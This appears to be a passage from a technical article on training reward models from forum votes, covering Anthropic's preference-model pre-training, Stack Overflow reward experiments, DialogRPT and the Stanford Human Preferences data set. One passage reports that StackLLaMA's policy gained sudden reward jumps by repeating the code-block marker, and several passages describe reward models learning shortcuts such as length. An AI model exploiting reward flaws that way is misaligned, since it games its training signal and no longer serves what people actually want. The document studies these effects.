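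The Wikipedia pairs came from undone edits rather than votes. Editors who undo another user's change sometimes note that they suspected vandalism. The team took the affected section of the page before and after such a change was undone and labelled the restored version as better.

### Pre-training on votes before fine-tuning

Askell and colleagues trained on the forum pairs in an intermediate stage, which they called preference model pre-training, between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human comparisons. They hoped this would improve sample efficiency, the accuracy a model reaches with a given number of labelled examples. A network that has already learned from votes what people tend to like might need fewer expensive comparisons.

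Anthropic tested this on seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Each model first trained as a language model on 400 billion tokens, then made one pass through the forum data before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning tasks differed considerably from the forum data. In Learn to Summarize, the model had to predict trained workers' choices between pairs of summaries. In HellaSwag, it had to pick the most sensible continuation of a described event. Five other data sets covered ethical judgements, such as whether an action is acceptable or which of two experiences is more pleasant.

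With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training on the mixture clearly raised average accuracy for models with more than about 1 billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still benefited, but less. Askell and colleagues plotted these gains without giving exact figures. For the 52-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came with fewer than about 10,000 fine-tuning pairs. One would expect this if pre-training supplies general knowledge about preferences that a model could also learn from enough direct examples.

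Even so, the largest model was worse at picking the winner in unseen forum pairs than the trend across model sizes would predict. The team did not know why, but suggested that it might have had too little data or unsuitable training settings, or that randomness in the labels might have limited it. The last possibility fits the evidence that luck and posting time influence vote totals. Despite its poor score at predicting votes, the model learned something useful, since it gained more from pre-training than the smaller models did.

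Models trained on Stack Exchange pairs and then on summaries also gave accurate probabilities, except for the smallest. When the gap between two scores implied a 73 per cent chance that people would prefer a summary, people preferred it about 73 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning had evidently replaced the scale of the forum scores with one that fitted the new task.

Anthropic used the same stage when training its next assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It first trained the reward models on the forum pairs, then fine-tuned them on comparisons by paid workers. The main data set had about 140,000 of these comparisons. The reward models' scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning, so forum votes indirectly influenced how the assistant learned to answer.

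### Binarisation

The experiments above did not use the forum pairs in their original form. Askell and colleagues first converted every comparison into two new ones, a step they called binarisation. If answer A beat answer B, the new pairs were

$$\text{GOOD:}A\succ\text{BAD:}A\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{BAD:}B\succ\text{GOOD:}B$$

Binarisation adds the tag GOOD or BAD to the network's input. Each new pair contains the same answer twice, once with each tag, and the network is trained to give the higher reward to the copy with the right tag. It therefore no longer compares A with B directly. Binarisation also doubles the number of pairs.

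This turns the comparison into the yes/no training described earlier. Let $d(x)$ be the reward for text $x$ with the tag GOOD minus its reward with the tag BAD. The losses for the two new pairs add up to

$$-\log\sigma(d(A))-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d(B))\bigr)$$

which is binary cross-entropy, with $\sigma(d(x))$ as the predicted probability that $x$ won its original pair. Ordinary yes/no labels can teach a network which questions are popular, because answers to popular questions pass a fixed threshold more often. Binarised pairs avoid this, since every question supplies exactly one winner and one loser.

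The label still depends on the other answer in the pair. In the invented thread, answer B is labeled good if the researcher happens to draw it with C and bad if they draw it with A. Over millions of questions, texts like B should get a mix of labels, and the network should learn to predict neither label with confidence.

Binarised pre-training worked better than pre-training on the original pairs. On average, accuracy after fine-tuning was about 5 points higher with 500 fine-tuning pairs and about 2 points higher with 5,000, although the results varied a lot between tasks. This surprised some of the team, because a reward model is supposed to rank texts, and binarisation throws away the direct comparison between them.

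Askell and colleagues suggested that ranked pre-training teaches the network too specific an order. Forum users may rank texts very differently from the people who label the final task, in which case the network must unlearn the first ranking before it can learn the second. They suggested that binarised training teaches the network which features of a text matter, but with a less rigid order.

### The scrambled symbols

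To test this explanation, the team built an artificial task in which they could control how much the two rankings disagreed. They used the 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, as symbols and put them in a random order. Each text repeated one symbol several times, and the better of two texts was the one whose symbol came earlier in the order. The texts had no meaning, so the network could only learn each symbol's rank.

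The team then made four altered rankings by swapping random symbols. They pre-trained a separate model on each altered ranking, then fine-tuned each model on the original ranking. The last column below is calculated from the number of swaps.

| Altered ranking | Random swaps | Expected share of symbols that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly scrambled | 10 | 3% |
| Moderately scrambled | 40 | 11% |
| Strongly scrambled | 160 | 38% |
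| Very strongly scrambled | 640 | 85% |

The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples the model needed to learn the original. With enough scrambling, it did worse than a model without any preference pre-training. A fifth model trained on binary data, which labeled symbols from the first half of the original order good and the rest bad. It learned about as efficiently as the model trained on the moderately scrambled ranking.

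The experiment strongly supports one part of the explanation, that a conflicting ranking can do harm. By the same logic, votes from a forum whose users have very unusual tastes could be worse than no votes. The evidence about binarisation is weaker, because the binary labels came from the original ranking and so never conflicted with the final task. Forum votes conflict with it to some extent, and binarising them doesn't remove that conflict. A closer test would have binarised one of the scrambled rankings and compared the result with training on that ranking directly.

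The artificial labels also differed from the vote-based ones because a symbol just above the middle of the order was always labelled good, whereas a middling forum answer is labelled good in some pairs and bad in others. Binarised forum data still gave better results, but the reason is uncertain.

### Why the preference loss needed help

Pre-training on votes only worked well when the network also kept practising ordinary language modelling. Askell and colleagues therefore minimised the sum of two losses:

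$$L_{\text{total}}=\lambda L_{\text{PM}}+\mu L_{\text{LM}}$$

Here $L_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference loss on the pair, and $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the network predicts each token of the better text. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ were both 1. To see what each part contributed, the team pre-trained models on Reddit with different combinations and then fine-tuned them all the same way on summaries and HellaSwag.

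| Loss during pre-training | Result after fine-tuning, compared with no such pre-training |
|---|---|
| Language modelling only | About the same |
| Preference only | Better with few fine-tuning pairs, but eventually worse |
| Both | Consistently better |

The language-modelling result shows that the gains didn't come just from training on more Reddit comments, since the language-modelling loss alone would then have been enough. The comparisons must also have contributed, although their benefit didn't last without that loss.

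The team hypothesized that the preference loss alone encourages shortcuts. A network can often predict the winner from trivial features such as the length of a text or how often certain words appear. These features help with forum pairs but not with other tasks. Predicting the next word, however, requires information about the text's meaning. The hypothesis is plausible for votes, since voters on Stack Exchange tend to choose longer answers. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which features the networks used.

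Later work found a similar benefit during fine-tuning. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) kept the layer that predicts words and trained it alongside the new layer that produces the reward. They tested 2-billion-parameter models on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differed from the training data. Training both layers raised accuracy from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent with 400,000 training examples, and from 70.3 to 78.7 per cent with 40,000. On new examples from the same source as the training data, the gain with 400,000 training examples was only about 1 point.

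Yang and colleagues offered a somewhat different reason. The reward layer starts with random numbers, and its errors early in training can distort what the rest of the network has already learned. Under either explanation, the damage should appear mainly on unfamiliar text, which matches the results.

### Pre-training without votes

Some of Anthropic's results leave it unclear how much the votes themselves contributed. Pre-training on Wikipedia repairs also improved sample efficiency, even though nobody had voted on the repairs. When the team combined two summary models, one pre-trained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, accuracy rose by only about half a point, so the models had apparently learned similar things about summaries from the two sites' votes.

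In another experiment, Askell and colleagues kept the better comment from each Reddit pair but replaced the worse one with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to imitate the better comments. Training on the new pairs gave significantly better results on HellaSwag and somewhat better results on summaries than training on the original pairs, but mixed results on ethical judgements. The team suspected that the new pairs had an advantage because HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries also came from language models. Votes still selected the better comments, but the worse text did not have to come from comments with low vote totals.

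Researchers have since developed ways to pre-train reward models without any votes. In *GRAM* (2025), a language model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, which requires no preference labels, and then learns from human preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also adds a pre-training stage before supervised fine-tuning. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Fan and colleagues trained a text reward model on web passages by treating a passage's real continuation as the winner and other passages' continuations as losers. Such pairs are even easier to collect than votes and don't depend on when a text appeared or how many people saw it. But a continuation can fit its passage and still be unhelpful or false, so these labels contain no direct information about what readers like.

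## Clipped scores and log-scaled pairs on Stack Overflow

Askell and colleagues trained only on pairs, and their models later learned from human comparisons as well. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had no human comparisons and relied on votes. They built two reward models from the same set of Python questions on Stack Overflow, one by regression and one from pairs, and tried each in PPO. The regression reward worked, but with the pairwise reward the language model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences.

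They kept only questions about how to use a programming interface, and dropped questions and answers with images, links or code blocks. They excluded code because there was no established way to score generated code. This left 6,946 questions for training and 1,000 for validation, with all the validation questions posted after 14 December 2021. Programming answers without code are an unusual sample, and the filter might well have removed every answer in the invented thread about repeated list entries.

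### Votes as regression targets

The procedure for regression has four steps:

1. Divide each answer's votes by the number of answers to its question.
2. Pool the results for all questions and set a lower and an upper limit from their interquartile range.
3. If a score lies outside the limits, clip it to the range from −1 to 1.
4. Otherwise, divide it by the largest absolute value among the remaining scores of the same sign.

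The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores, so a few famous answers hardly affect it. The limits usually lie 1.5 times this width below the lower quartile and above the upper quartile. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't publish their limits. Their listing is terse, so step 4 is the most natural reading but may not be correct. The targets end up between −1 and 1, which Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk say stabilised training.

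### Votes as pairs

The procedure for pairs has two steps:

1. Give every answer a log-scaled score by Anthropic's rule, with the same bonus for acceptance and the same floor at −1, but round the logarithm up.
2. For each question with several answers, compare every answer with the one that has the highest score.

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk round scores up, whereas Askell and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole number. With rounding up, a score of 2 covers 2 to 3 votes rather than 2 to 4, and a score of 3 covers 4 to 7 rather than 5 to 10. Answers with 3 and 4 votes therefore produce a label when scores are rounded up but tie when they are rounded to the nearest whole number, and the reverse is true for answers with 4 and 5 votes. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk cite Askell and colleagues without mentioning the change. It is probably not a misprint, since *Improving question answering in programming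 domain with pretrained language model finetuning* (Gorbatovski, Razin and colleagues, 2024) also rounds up.

Step 2 matters more because a good but not outstanding answer can only lose comparisons here. Askell and colleagues drew two answers at random, so such an answer won some comparisons and lost others.

### One question through both procedures

Suppose that the quartiles of the divided scores are 0 and 2. The interquartile range is then 2 and the limits are −3 and 5. If the largest score within the limits is exactly 5, the invented thread gives these results:

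| Answer | Net score | Divided by 3 answers | Regression target | Log-scaled score | Pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepted) | 100 | 33.3 | 1 | 8 | Beats B and C |
| B | 40 | 13.3 | 1 | 6 | Loses to A |
| C | 6 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | Loses to A |

The regression model learns that A and B are equally good and that both are better than C. The pairwise model learns that A is better than B and C, but learns nothing about how B and C compare. Both procedures favour the answer posted first, and neither uses posting times.

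### What dividing by the number of answers corrects

Questions with more traffic tend to attract more answers as well as more votes, so the number of answers is a rough proxy for popularity, but it works poorly for small threads. Suppose two questions have two answers each, but one has 50,000 readers and the other has 500. If every answer earns one net vote per 100 readers, each answer scores 500 on the busy question and 5 on the quiet one. Dividing by the number of answers gives 250 and 2.5, and applying the limits above gives targets of 1 and 0.5, even though readers liked all four answers equally.

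Age causes the same problem, because an old question may have thousands of votes and still only two answers. Dividing by the number of answers changes nothing when a question has only one. It can also penalise an answer because other people reply. If seven more users answered in the invented thread, A's divided score would fall from 33.3 to 10, even though its text and votes stayed the same. Dividing by the question's view count, which Stack Overflow displays, would have corrected for traffic more directly. The pairwise procedure doesn't need a correction for traffic.

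### Generated answers as bad examples

The 3,076 questions with several answers yielded only 1,804 comparisons, so at least 1,272 of the questions yielded none, probably because their answers had tied scores. To get more data, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk fine-tuned GPT Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters, on the Stack Overflow answers and used it to generate 6,872 answers to questions that had only one. They treated all the generated answers as bad because most of those they checked were uninformative or wrong. The pairwise data labeled each generated answer as the worse of its pair, and the regression data gave each a random target from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.1.

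On validation data, the regression model reached 93 per cent accuracy and the pairwise model 95 per cent, but these figures measure different things. The regression model was counted as correct whenever its reward had the same sign as the target. It could have scored C above A in the invented thread without losing accuracy, because both targets are positive. The pairwise model was counted as correct only when it gave the better answer the higher reward.

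The generated answers may also have inflated both figures. Their regression targets were almost always negative, while those of upvoted answers were positive, so a network that could recognise GPT Neo's writing would get most signs right. In about 79 per cent of the pairs, the losing answer was generated. If the validation pairs had the same mix and the model got all the generated ones right, it needed only 76 per cent accuracy on the real pairs to reach 95 per cent overall. In their later study, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained reward models on real pairs alone, which reached 68 and 75 per cent.

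Another result casts doubt on the 93 per cent figure. The regression model had learned to score the fine-tuned GPT Neo's answers at about −0.5, but it gave the same language model's answers to the validation questions an average reward of +0.13. It had apparently not learned a general rule for recognising bad answers.

### Results with the regression reward

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk compared four language models by having each write ten answers to every validation question. SacreBLEU, Rouge 1 and Rouge 2 count words or phrases that an answer shares with the one on Stack Overflow, while BertScore uses a neural network to compare their meanings. The table gives averages over all ten answers.

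| Measure | 125M, as released | 125M, fine-tuned | 125M, fine-tuned, then PPO | 2.7B, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | 0.0433 | 0.0484 | 0.0489 | 0.0455 |
| Rouge 1 | 0.1816 | 0.1903 | 0.1884 | 0.1906 |
| Rouge 2 | 0.0233 | 0.0237 | 0.0230 | 0.0275 |
| BertScore | 0.9420 | 0.9483 | 0.9493 | 0.9417 |
| Regression reward | −0.148 | 0.126 | 0.187 | −0.112 |
| Pairwise reward | −1.012 | −0.017 | 0.396 | −0.037 |

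After PPO, the small model scored higher than a model with over 20 times as many parameters on SacreBLEU and BertScore, but lower on both Rouge measures. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk call the two models comparable. However, the large model was not fine-tuned on Stack Overflow, and fine-tuning accounts for most of the small model's improvement. Fine-tuning raised its SacreBLEU score by 0.0051, while PPO added 0.0005 and slightly lowered both Rouge scores.

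The pairwise reward is better evidence that PPO helped, because the pairwise model wasn't used in this training run. Its average reward also rose, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This evidence is limited because both reward models were trained on the same generated answers and could share the same faults. Their rankings of individual answers also barely agreed, although both models derived from the same votes. PPO didn't improve the best answer out of ten, which had an average regression reward of 0.375 before PPO and 0.371 after.

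The two researchers also marked the small models' answers to 100 random questions as useful or not useful. They used these ratings to test the measures, not to compare the models. For each measure, they ranked the ten answers to each question, divided 1 by the position of the first useful answer, and averaged the results across questions. A measure that always put a useful answer first would score 1.

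| Measure | 125M, as released | 125M, fine-tuned | 125M, fine-tuned, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression reward | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Pairwise reward | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Rouge 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Rouge 1 did best on the first two models, and the regression reward did best on the third. That is respectable for the reward models, since Rouge compares each answer with a human-written one that the reward models aren't given. But Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk don't report how many of each model's answers were useful, so we can't tell from their ratings whether PPO helped. They published no ratings for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

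### Why the pairwise reward may have failed

The most obvious possible cause is the scale of the reward. The regression targets lie between −1 and 1, but the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's score rises further above the other's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the resulting scores as unbounded. Thousands of easy pairs in which the losing answer was generated would encourage wide gaps. On the fine-tuned model's answers, the pairwise reward had a standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 0.086 for the regression reward.

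This affects how well the penalty in PPO restrains the language model. Researchers measure the model's distance from its starting point by its KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its own answers. If the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty lies at a KL divergence of

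$$\frac{\tau^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk started with $\beta=0.2$, which gives 0.09 for the regression reward and 12.8 for the pairwise one. Their software adjusted $\beta$ during training to bring this value to 6. At first, the regression reward could therefore hardly change the model, while the pairwise reward moved it about twice as far as intended. The calculation is rough because the published spreads include differences between questions, but it suggests the regression run may have been stable partly because the model changed so little.

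A large reward scale alone does not explain the collapse, though. OpenAI's original 2019 code rescaled rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk describe no such step, but their pairwise reward already had a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.01 on the fine-tuned model's answers, so rescaling would have changed almost nothing.

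Training on pairs leaves the zero point arbitrary, so it could still have differed from question to question. PPO trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward and subtracts this prediction from the reward, but the prediction is inaccurate early in training.

The shortage of real pairs is another plausible cause. In experiments with artificial preferences, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reward models of every size stayed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same data four times didn't help. The 1,804 real comparisons fall just below that threshold, and the reward model may have learned little from the generated ones about what makes one human answer better than another. PPO could then have produced text that looked unlike GPT Neo's usual writing but wasn't any good.

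Beyond that threshold, more data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 1,804 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 24 per cent. The formula also implies that a model trained on few comparisons should stay closer to its starting point, which makes a strong initial pull more dangerous.

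Finally, the model was very small, at 125 million parameters, and limited memory forced Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk to cut parts of the questions. The regression run had the same limitations and didn't collapse, so they can't fully explain the collapse, but a flawed reward may harm a small model more.

The study doesn't separate these causes. The two reward models also differed in training data, learning rate and batch size. A cleaner test would have scaled both rewards to the same mean and spread on each question before PPO, then repeated the pairwise run with more real pairs and with a larger model.

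### Later pairwise rewards

Pairwise rewards from votes can work in PPO. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes StackLLaMA, which used 100,000 pairs from Stack Exchange and the same software library that Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk used. The smallest LLaMA model has 7 billion parameters, 56 times as many as the small GPT Neo. StackLLaMA's developers subtracted a baseline from the reward and recommend ranking two answers rather than predicting a rating. Extracts from their guide, *StackLlama*, also mention failed runs and sudden jumps in reward when the model repeated the marker for a block of code. The reward model had learned that answers with code usually rank high.

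Gorbatovski and colleagues switched to pairs in their later study, which used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They considered regression scores hard to apply because votes depend on time, the number of answers and voting habits. They also stopped using generated answers as bad examples after finding the new model's answers acceptable, and added paraphrases of human answers instead. Their new reward was the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the question and the answer, which always lies between −1 and 1. They reported no collapse during PPO this time. Human raters found 45.8 per cent of the answers relevant, correct and useful, compared with 42.4 per cent before PPO. With about 300 answers per model, this difference could easily be due to chance. Because the model, the data and the form of the reward all changed, the later study doesn't show what had gone wrong before.

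A newer algorithm avoids the problem of zero and scale altogether. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, generates a group of answers to each question and replaces each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same effect as rewards of 4, 5 and 6. The regression and pairwise rewards would therefore enter training on the same scale, and any popularity bonus for the whole question would cancel out. The order of the answers still matters, because ranking errors within a group push the language model in the wrong direction (*GRRM*, 2026).

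*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from Nvidia, made it possible to compare regression and pairwise training fairly by adding pairwise preferences to answers that already had ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used this data to train many models and found that regression performed much better, although earlier work had found little difference at about 70 billion parameters. These results are consistent with regression's advantage in a small model, but they come from ratings that people gave to each answer on request, not from vote counts.

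## Pairs matched by posting time

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk rescaled vote counts but ignored posting times, so an answer that had been online for years kept its advantage over a new one. Two Reddit data sets did not rescale the counts but restricted which comments were compared. DialogRPT paired only replies posted within an hour of each other. Stanford Human Preferences kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score.

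### Replies within an hour of each other

Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* (2020) is a set of models that predict how Reddit users will react to a reply in a conversation. Developers had mostly trained dialogue models to imitate human replies, which doesn't train a model to prefer engaging replies to dull ones. Votes and follow-up comments indicate which replies people find engaging, so Microsoft Research extracted 133 million pairs from Reddit to train DialogRPT.

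Both replies in a pair respond to the same comment, and at most one hour separates them. The winner is the one with more feedback, which the team measured in three ways:

- Width is the number of direct replies.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain of comments that follows.
- Updown is the net score.

A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can't be the winner. Without this condition, an offensive remark that drew fifty angry responses would count as a success on width.

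The team trained a separate model for each measure. Width and depth correlate only weakly with the net score (about 0.33 to 0.35), leaving almost 90 per cent of the variation unexplained. People evidently reply for reasons other than approval, such as disagreement or a wish for more detail. A developer who used width as a reward would train a chatbot to provoke replies, whether or not readers liked what it wrote.

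For validation and testing, Microsoft Research also required the two replies to differ by at least 20 votes for updown, 4 replies for width, and 4 levels for depth. Their ranks had to differ by at least 0.5, which is half the range if ranks run from 0 to 1. Training pairs did not have to meet these minimums, so some differed by only a vote or two.

### What an hour's head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how quickly readers lose interest in a thread. Suppose that the number of new readers halves every $T$ hours, and that everyone who arrives after a comment appears will see it. If two comments are $d$ hours apart, the earlier one gets

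$$2^{d/T}$$

times as many readers as the later one. With $T=3$, a gap of one hour gives the earlier comment 26 per cent more readers, a gap of six hours gives it four times as many, and a gap of a full day gives it 256 times as many. The one-hour limit removes the enormous advantages and leaves a modest one. In a faster thread, where interest halves every hour, the advantage could still reach two to one.

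A minimum gap of 20 votes does not reliably remove the earlier reply's remaining advantage. If the later reply in the first example gets 100 votes and readers like both replies equally, the earlier one gets about 126, enough to meet the minimum. Luck alone can also produce such a gap. If votes arrive independently, two replies that would each average 100 votes end up at least 20 apart about one time in six. The same gap is much stronger evidence of a real preference when the replies have 5 and 25 votes, so a fixed minimum filters pairs more strictly in quiet threads than in busy ones.

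A second benefit of the one-hour limit is that the two texts are closer to independent attempts, because someone who replies within minutes of another user has probably not read that user's reply. The limit also allows the earlier reply to be the preferred one. However, it excludes all pairs posted more than an hour apart, including those between a quick answer and a careful one that took an afternoon to write.

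### How well DialogRPT predicts feedback

Microsoft Research tested each model on 5,000 pairs. The table compares the results with two baselines that use an ordinary dialogue model. The first picks the reply to which the dialogue model assigns the higher probability given the comment, and the second picks the reply from which the model better predicts the comment.

| Measure | DialogRPT | More probable reply | Reply that better predicts the comment |
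|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.752 | 0.513 | 0.571 |
| Depth | 0.695 | 0.508 | 0.557 |
| Updown | 0.683 | 0.488 | 0.560 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so a reply's probability is almost useless for predicting its success. DialogRPT also beat baselines that used only a reply's length or its words, so it had learned more than a preference for long replies or popular terms. The difference between depth and updown is within the margin of error for 5,000 pairs. Width looks easier to predict, but the three tests use different minimum gaps and are not equally hard. All three figures would probably be lower on pairs with smaller gaps.

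The models read at most 50 tokens and cut the start of anything longer, so they suit short exchanges. In a demonstration, the updown model scored two replies to "I love NLP!", giving "Me too!" 0.111 and an offer of a free textbook 0.613. Developers can use such scores for best-of-N sampling. The language model DialoGPT rated "Yes, we can." as a likely reply to a question about whether we can restart 2020, but the updown model gave a higher score to a less likely reply about going back to the beginning.

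To rank computer-written replies, Microsoft Research combined the feedback models with a model that detects whether a reply fits the conversation and another that distinguishes human replies from DialoGPT's. Five people judged each pair of replies, and the combined ranking agreed with them better than the baselines did. The model that detects machine-written text was about 98 per cent accurate on Reddit. This supports the suspicion that Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk's reward models could have reached high accuracy by recognising GPT Neo's writing.

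Later results outside Reddit were much worse. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared DialogRPT's combined score with human ratings of replies in three collections of conversations.

| Conversations | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with length of reply |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | −0.033 | 0.086 |
| TopicalChat | 0.117 | 0.272 |
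| DailyDialog | 0.025 | 0.359 |

The score was almost unrelated to the ratings and correlated more strongly with length in all three. Durmus and colleagues suggest that such measures may rely on superficial features. A correlation can't establish this, because a long reply may have other qualities that the model rewards. DialogRPT also wasn't trained on these conversations, which cover everyday subjects or follow assigned topics and personas. But the results do show that a model can predict Reddit feedback well and still be poor at predicting how people rate replies elsewhere. Another measure that Durmus and colleagues tested, USL-H, reached 0.496 on PersonaChat, so the ratings there were not too noisy to predict.

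The published code can no longer rebuild Microsoft's data, because the Reddit archive it downloaded from has deleted the files. The trained models are still available.

### The later comment has to win

In 2023, researchers at Stanford released the Stanford Human Preferences data set (SHP), which contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. Both comments in a pair respond to the same question or instruction. The researchers chose communities with at least 100,000 subscribers where people value helpful answers and those answers have some objective basis. Askscience qualified, for example, but AskAmericans did not. Just over half of the pairs come from four communities, on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's views.

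The basic idea needs no estimate of traffic. An earlier comment has had more time to collect votes, so if a later one has overtaken it, the later one must have done better with the readers it had. Let $E$ be a comment's exposure, $q$ its net votes per reader and $s=Eq$ its score. If the later comment has no more readers than the earlier one, then

$$\frac{q_{\text{later}}}{q_{\text{earlier}}}=\frac{s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{earlier}}}\times\frac{E_{\text{earlier}}}{E_{\text{later}}}\ \ge\ \frac{s_{\text{later}}}{s_{\text{earlier}}}$$

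A later comment with twice the score of an earlier one is at least twice as popular per reader, apart from luck, because it has had less exposure. If the earlier comment has the higher score, its extra exposure could explain the whole lead, so the scores don't show which comment is more popular per reader. Stanford leaves such pairs out.

The two data sets treat the same thread quite differently:

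| Score of earlier comment | Score of later comment | Time between them | One-hour limit | SHP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 30 minutes | Later comment wins | Later comment wins |
| 80 | 50 | 30 minutes | Earlier comment wins | No pair |
| 50 | 80 | 10 hours | No pair | Later comment wins |
| 80 | 50 | 10 hours | No pair | No pair |

Stanford also used only unedited text posts from before 2023 that were not marked as adult content and had a score of at least 10. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, which means at least one more upvote than downvote, because Reddit scores in this data set start at 1. Stanford excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked the question.

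The minimum score removes most comments that nobody noticed, which would otherwise look like worse answers. It also removes every comment that readers disliked, so a reward model trained on SHP learns only from comparisons between answers that somebody approved of.

### An example from SHP-2

*SHP-2* extends the collection to 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. The pages for both data sets give two contradictory versions of the rule. According to the introduction, comment A is preferred if it came after B and still scored higher. In the list of selection criteria, A must have come "no later than" B, which would keep exactly the pairs that the introduction excludes.

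SHP defines the field `seconds_difference` as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other. It can never be negative, so the preferred comment was never posted before the other. Later users of SHP understand the pairs the same way. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), for example, describes the winner as the comment that has more votes and has not been visible for longer.

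An example from Academia Stack Exchange in *SHP-2* confirms it. A user who had anonymously reviewed a paper wanted to know what to say if its author asked about it.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A referee whom the authors later thanked by name | A physicist who refereed a paper by Einstein and Rosen |
| Time stamp | 1,490,989,560 | 1,491,012,608 |
| Date and time (UTC) | 31 March 2017, 19:46 | 1 April 2017, 02:10 |
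| Score | 2 | 5 |

The time stamps are 23,048 seconds apart, or about 6 hours and 24 minutes. The data set labels the second answer as preferred, with a score ratio of 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. The reversed rule would exclude this pair because the answer with more votes is the later one.

The pair also shows that a correctly applied label can be weak evidence. Stack Exchange scores start at 0, so if there were no downvotes, seven people voted and five of them chose the second answer. Seven fair coin tosses split at least this unevenly 45 per cent of the time. The six-hour head start matters more if most of the votes came on the first day, but it hardly matters if readers kept arriving for a long time, since six hours is less than 0.1 per cent of a year.

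A second example in *SHP-2* comes from a cooking community, where someone asked how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. A suggestion to use an enzyme scored 340, while a comment about raspberry stains on a dress scored 166. The ratio is only 2.05, but independent votes would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large by chance. The enzyme comment appeared two seconds after the other, so neither had a real head start. If they had appeared in the opposite order, Stanford would have had to discard the pair, although it would have been just as informative.

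### What the rule discards

In the invented thread about repeated list entries, all three pairs gave a misleading label. The SHP rule removes them because the earlier answer had more votes in each pair. DialogRPT's one-hour limit would remove them too, because the answers are hundreds of days apart. Neither approach can recover the right order, though, so the thread adds nothing to the training data.

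Many useful comparisons disappear in the same way. Suppose again that interest in a thread halves every three hours, and that one comment is posted six hours after another. The later comment gets a quarter as many readers. If readers like it twice as much, it still gets only half as many votes, and the SHP rule drops the pair. The later comment counts as the winner only if readers like it more than four times as much.

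The rule also drops pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better. If an expert gives an excellent answer within ten minutes and nobody improves on it, that answer never wins a comparison. A question contributes pairs only if a later answer outscored an earlier one, so SHP overrepresents threads whose first answers were beatable.

More importantly, the rule creates a new link between posting time and the label, because the preferred comment in every pair is the later one. If three comments score 20, 30 and 10 in the order they were posted, the only pair is the first and second, with the second preferred. The third scored lowest, but the data don't show this because it appears in no pair. Stanford shuffles which comment is called A and which is called B, so a model can't learn the posting order from the layout, but it might still learn it from the text. Any model that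 could identify the later of two comments would predict every SHP label correctly without using any information about quality.

Suppose, for example, that 20 per cent of later comments and 5 per cent of earlier ones contain "as others have said", and that the phrase has no effect on votes. The phrase appears only in the later comment in 19 per cent of pairs (0.20 × 0.95), and only in the earlier one in 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80). The table gives the share of these pairs in which the comment with the phrase wins.

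| How the researcher selects pairs | Comment with the phrase wins |
|---|---|
| All pairs, if earlier comments win 70 per cent of the time | 37% |
| Equal exposure, with either comment able to win | 50% |
| SHP rule | 83% |

Without any correction, a reward model would learn to penalise the phrase because late comments get fewer votes. The SHP rule here replaces that bias towards early comments with one towards late comments, so the reward model would learn to reward the phrase. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 83 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(19/4)$, or about 1.56, for a phrase that readers don't care about.

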